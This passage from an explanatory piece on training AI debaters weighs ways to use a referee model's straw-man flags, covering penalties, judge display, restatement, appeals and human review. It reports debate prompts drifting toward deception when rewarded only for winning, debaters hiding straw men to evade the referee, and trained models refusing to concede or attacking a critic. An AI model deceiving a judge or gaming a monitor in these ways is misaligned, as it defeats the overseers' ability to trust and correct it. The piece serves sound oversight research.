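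The most successful tactics can also change late in training. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 prompts for debaters, divided into seven families such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts competed in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. In most families, the researchers dropped the weaker half after each round, and a model wrote new versions of the rest. The version of the experiment that rewarded persuasion scored prompts only on winning.

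In one run of 20 rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, the rationality prompts led until the deception prompts overtook them in the last two rounds. A builder who checked halfway through would have seen rational argument winning. This was only one run, and it changed the prompts rather than the model. In another run, prompts with higher ratings tended to help the judge choose the right answer, so success didn't generally depend on misleading the judge.

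Flags become less reliable as debaters improve, even if the referee's error rates stay the same. If the penalty works and straw men fall from 10% of turns to 2%, the share of flags that are correct drops from 34% to about 9%. Most penalties would then go to debaters who had argued fairly. The builder may be able to reduce the penalty then, but removing it could bring the straw men back.

The number of flags is a poor guide to whether the penalty is working. At the start of the example, the referee flags 23% of all turns. Two very different changes could reduce this to about 18%:

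- Debaters use fewer straw men, which fall from 10% of turns to 2%.
- Debaters use as many as before but hide them better, so recall falls from 0.783 to 0.30.

In the second case, the penalty would have to rise from 0.11 to about 0.53 to discourage straw men. The builder can't tell the cases apart without reading the debates.

The builder should therefore pause at regular intervals and have people label a random sample of recent turns, including turns that the referee didn't flag. These labels show how common straw men are, how many the referee misses, and which fair turns it flags. The builder can then repeat the earlier validation with planted straw men that copy the debaters' latest tactics. If recall has fallen, the builder can retrain the referee, but should set aside some labelled debates to test the new version.

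### Choosing what a flag does

A direct penalty is only one way to use a flag. The table compares it with four others.

| Use of the flag | Effect on a debater who used a straw man | Effect of a false flag | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | Loses a fixed amount of reward | Loses the same amount | Depends entirely on the referee's accuracy |
| Show it to the judge | Loses support if the judge agrees | Small, if the judge checks the flag | The judge may accept or ignore flags without checking |
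| Require a restatement | Has to remove the distortion | Has to reword or explain a fair reply | Gives little reason not to try again |
| Let the debaters contest it | Has to find words that support the restatement | Can clear the flag by quoting the opponent | Adds another argument for someone to judge |
| Human review | Loses reward if the reviewer agrees | None if the reviewer disagrees | Slow and expensive |

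**A direct penalty** is the simplest option, and it works even when the judge doesn't notice a straw man. It suits offences that a program can identify almost perfectly, such as the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. If an exact-match check found 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine quotations, a penalty of about 0.07 would cancel out a 7-point advantage, and an honest debater would lose less than a thousandth of a win per quotation. Current evidence doesn't justify the same confidence in a model that looks for straw men.

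If the flag is shown to the judge instead of triggering a fixed penalty, the judge can ignore it when it is wrong. Suppose a correct flag lowers the debater's chance of winning by 13 points, but a wrong one lowers it by only 4 because the judge compares the two passages. A straw man would then have a net effect of 0.07 − 0.783 × 0.13, or about −0.03, so it would no longer be worth using. A forceful, fair rebuttal would lose 0.60 × 0.04, or about 0.02, which is about a tenth of its loss under the larger direct penalty.

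Judges may not check the flags. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points for three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem instead of just summarising what the critic said.

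In a sample of correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairs checked the answer for themselves in 91% to 100% of debates. In the other two pairs, judges checked less often when a critic took part; for gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% to 31%. A flag could also lead a judge to check less often if the judge treats it as an official ruling. A builder can test this by showing the judge some deliberately false flags and counting how many it rejects.

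A correct flag may also fail to change the verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to persuade the judge of the right verdict, but the critic made slow progress, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. The flag should therefore include an instruction to disregard the distorted attack and a note that the flagged debater may still have the better case.

**Requiring a restatement.** The debater has to correct a flagged turn before the judge reads it. In the traffic debate, the second debater would have to replace "ban cars" with "charge cars", and any objection that only applied to a ban would no longer make sense. If the referee had wrongly flagged a fair reply, the debater could add her opponent's exact words and keep her criticism. The added words shouldn't count towards her word limit, because a false flag would then leave her less room to argue.

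A restatement alone does little to deter straw men, because a debater can try one and correct it if caught. The referee misses 21.7% of them, so each attempt still gains an average of 0.217 × 0.07, or about 0.015 of a win. A small penalty for each flag can remove this incentive. If the alternative is a forceful rebuttal that the referee flags 60% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 0.08. A fair debater then loses about 0.05 per rebuttal instead of 0.23. This assumes that corrected turns contain no new distortion and that rewording a fair reply doesn't make it less persuasive.

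The builder should allow only one correction per turn. A referee with a systematic error will probably flag the new version too, and a fair debater might keep softening her criticism until the referee accepts it. Comparing a sample of original and corrected turns would show whether debaters are softening fair criticism.

A debater flagged for misrepresenting her opponent could contest the flag by quoting words that commit him to the position she described. Her opponent could also withdraw the complaint by accepting her description, but few opponents who benefit from the flag are likely to do this. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding as training went on, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

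The evidence on whether a rebuttal would help is mixed. For the three pairs in which a critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, a rebuttal helped when the judge was weakened, making the solver almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the solver also began to write in capitals and accuse the critic. An appeal against a flag should therefore be short and consist mainly of a quotation, which a program can check against the transcript. A second model could then decide whether the quoted words support the restatement. Ideally, this model would come from a different family, so that it is less likely to repeat the referee's mistake.

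**Human review.** If a person had to confirm each flag before it affected reward, most false accusations would do no harm. But in the example, reviewers would have to read 230 flags for 1,000 turns, and training can involve far more turns than people could review. Reviewers would also never see the 22 straw men that the referee missed.

Checking only a few flags weakens the deterrent. Suppose people review a random 5% of flags, never make a mistake, and penalise only the straw men they confirm. A straw man then has a 0.05 × 0.783, or about 4%, chance of leading to a penalty, so the penalty would have to be worth more than 1.8 wins to deter it. Such rare, large penalties would also make the reward very noisy.

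Reviewers can make mistakes too, especially if they see the referee's answer first. Mouchel and colleagues' crowd workers readily accepted GPT-4's labels but often disagreed when they had to choose their own. Reviewers should therefore see the original position and the reply without the flag, with flagged replies mixed among ones the referee passed. Their time is probably better spent on the regular samples that measure the referee's accuracy than on individual penalties, because one correction to the referee can prevent the same mistake in thousands of later debates.
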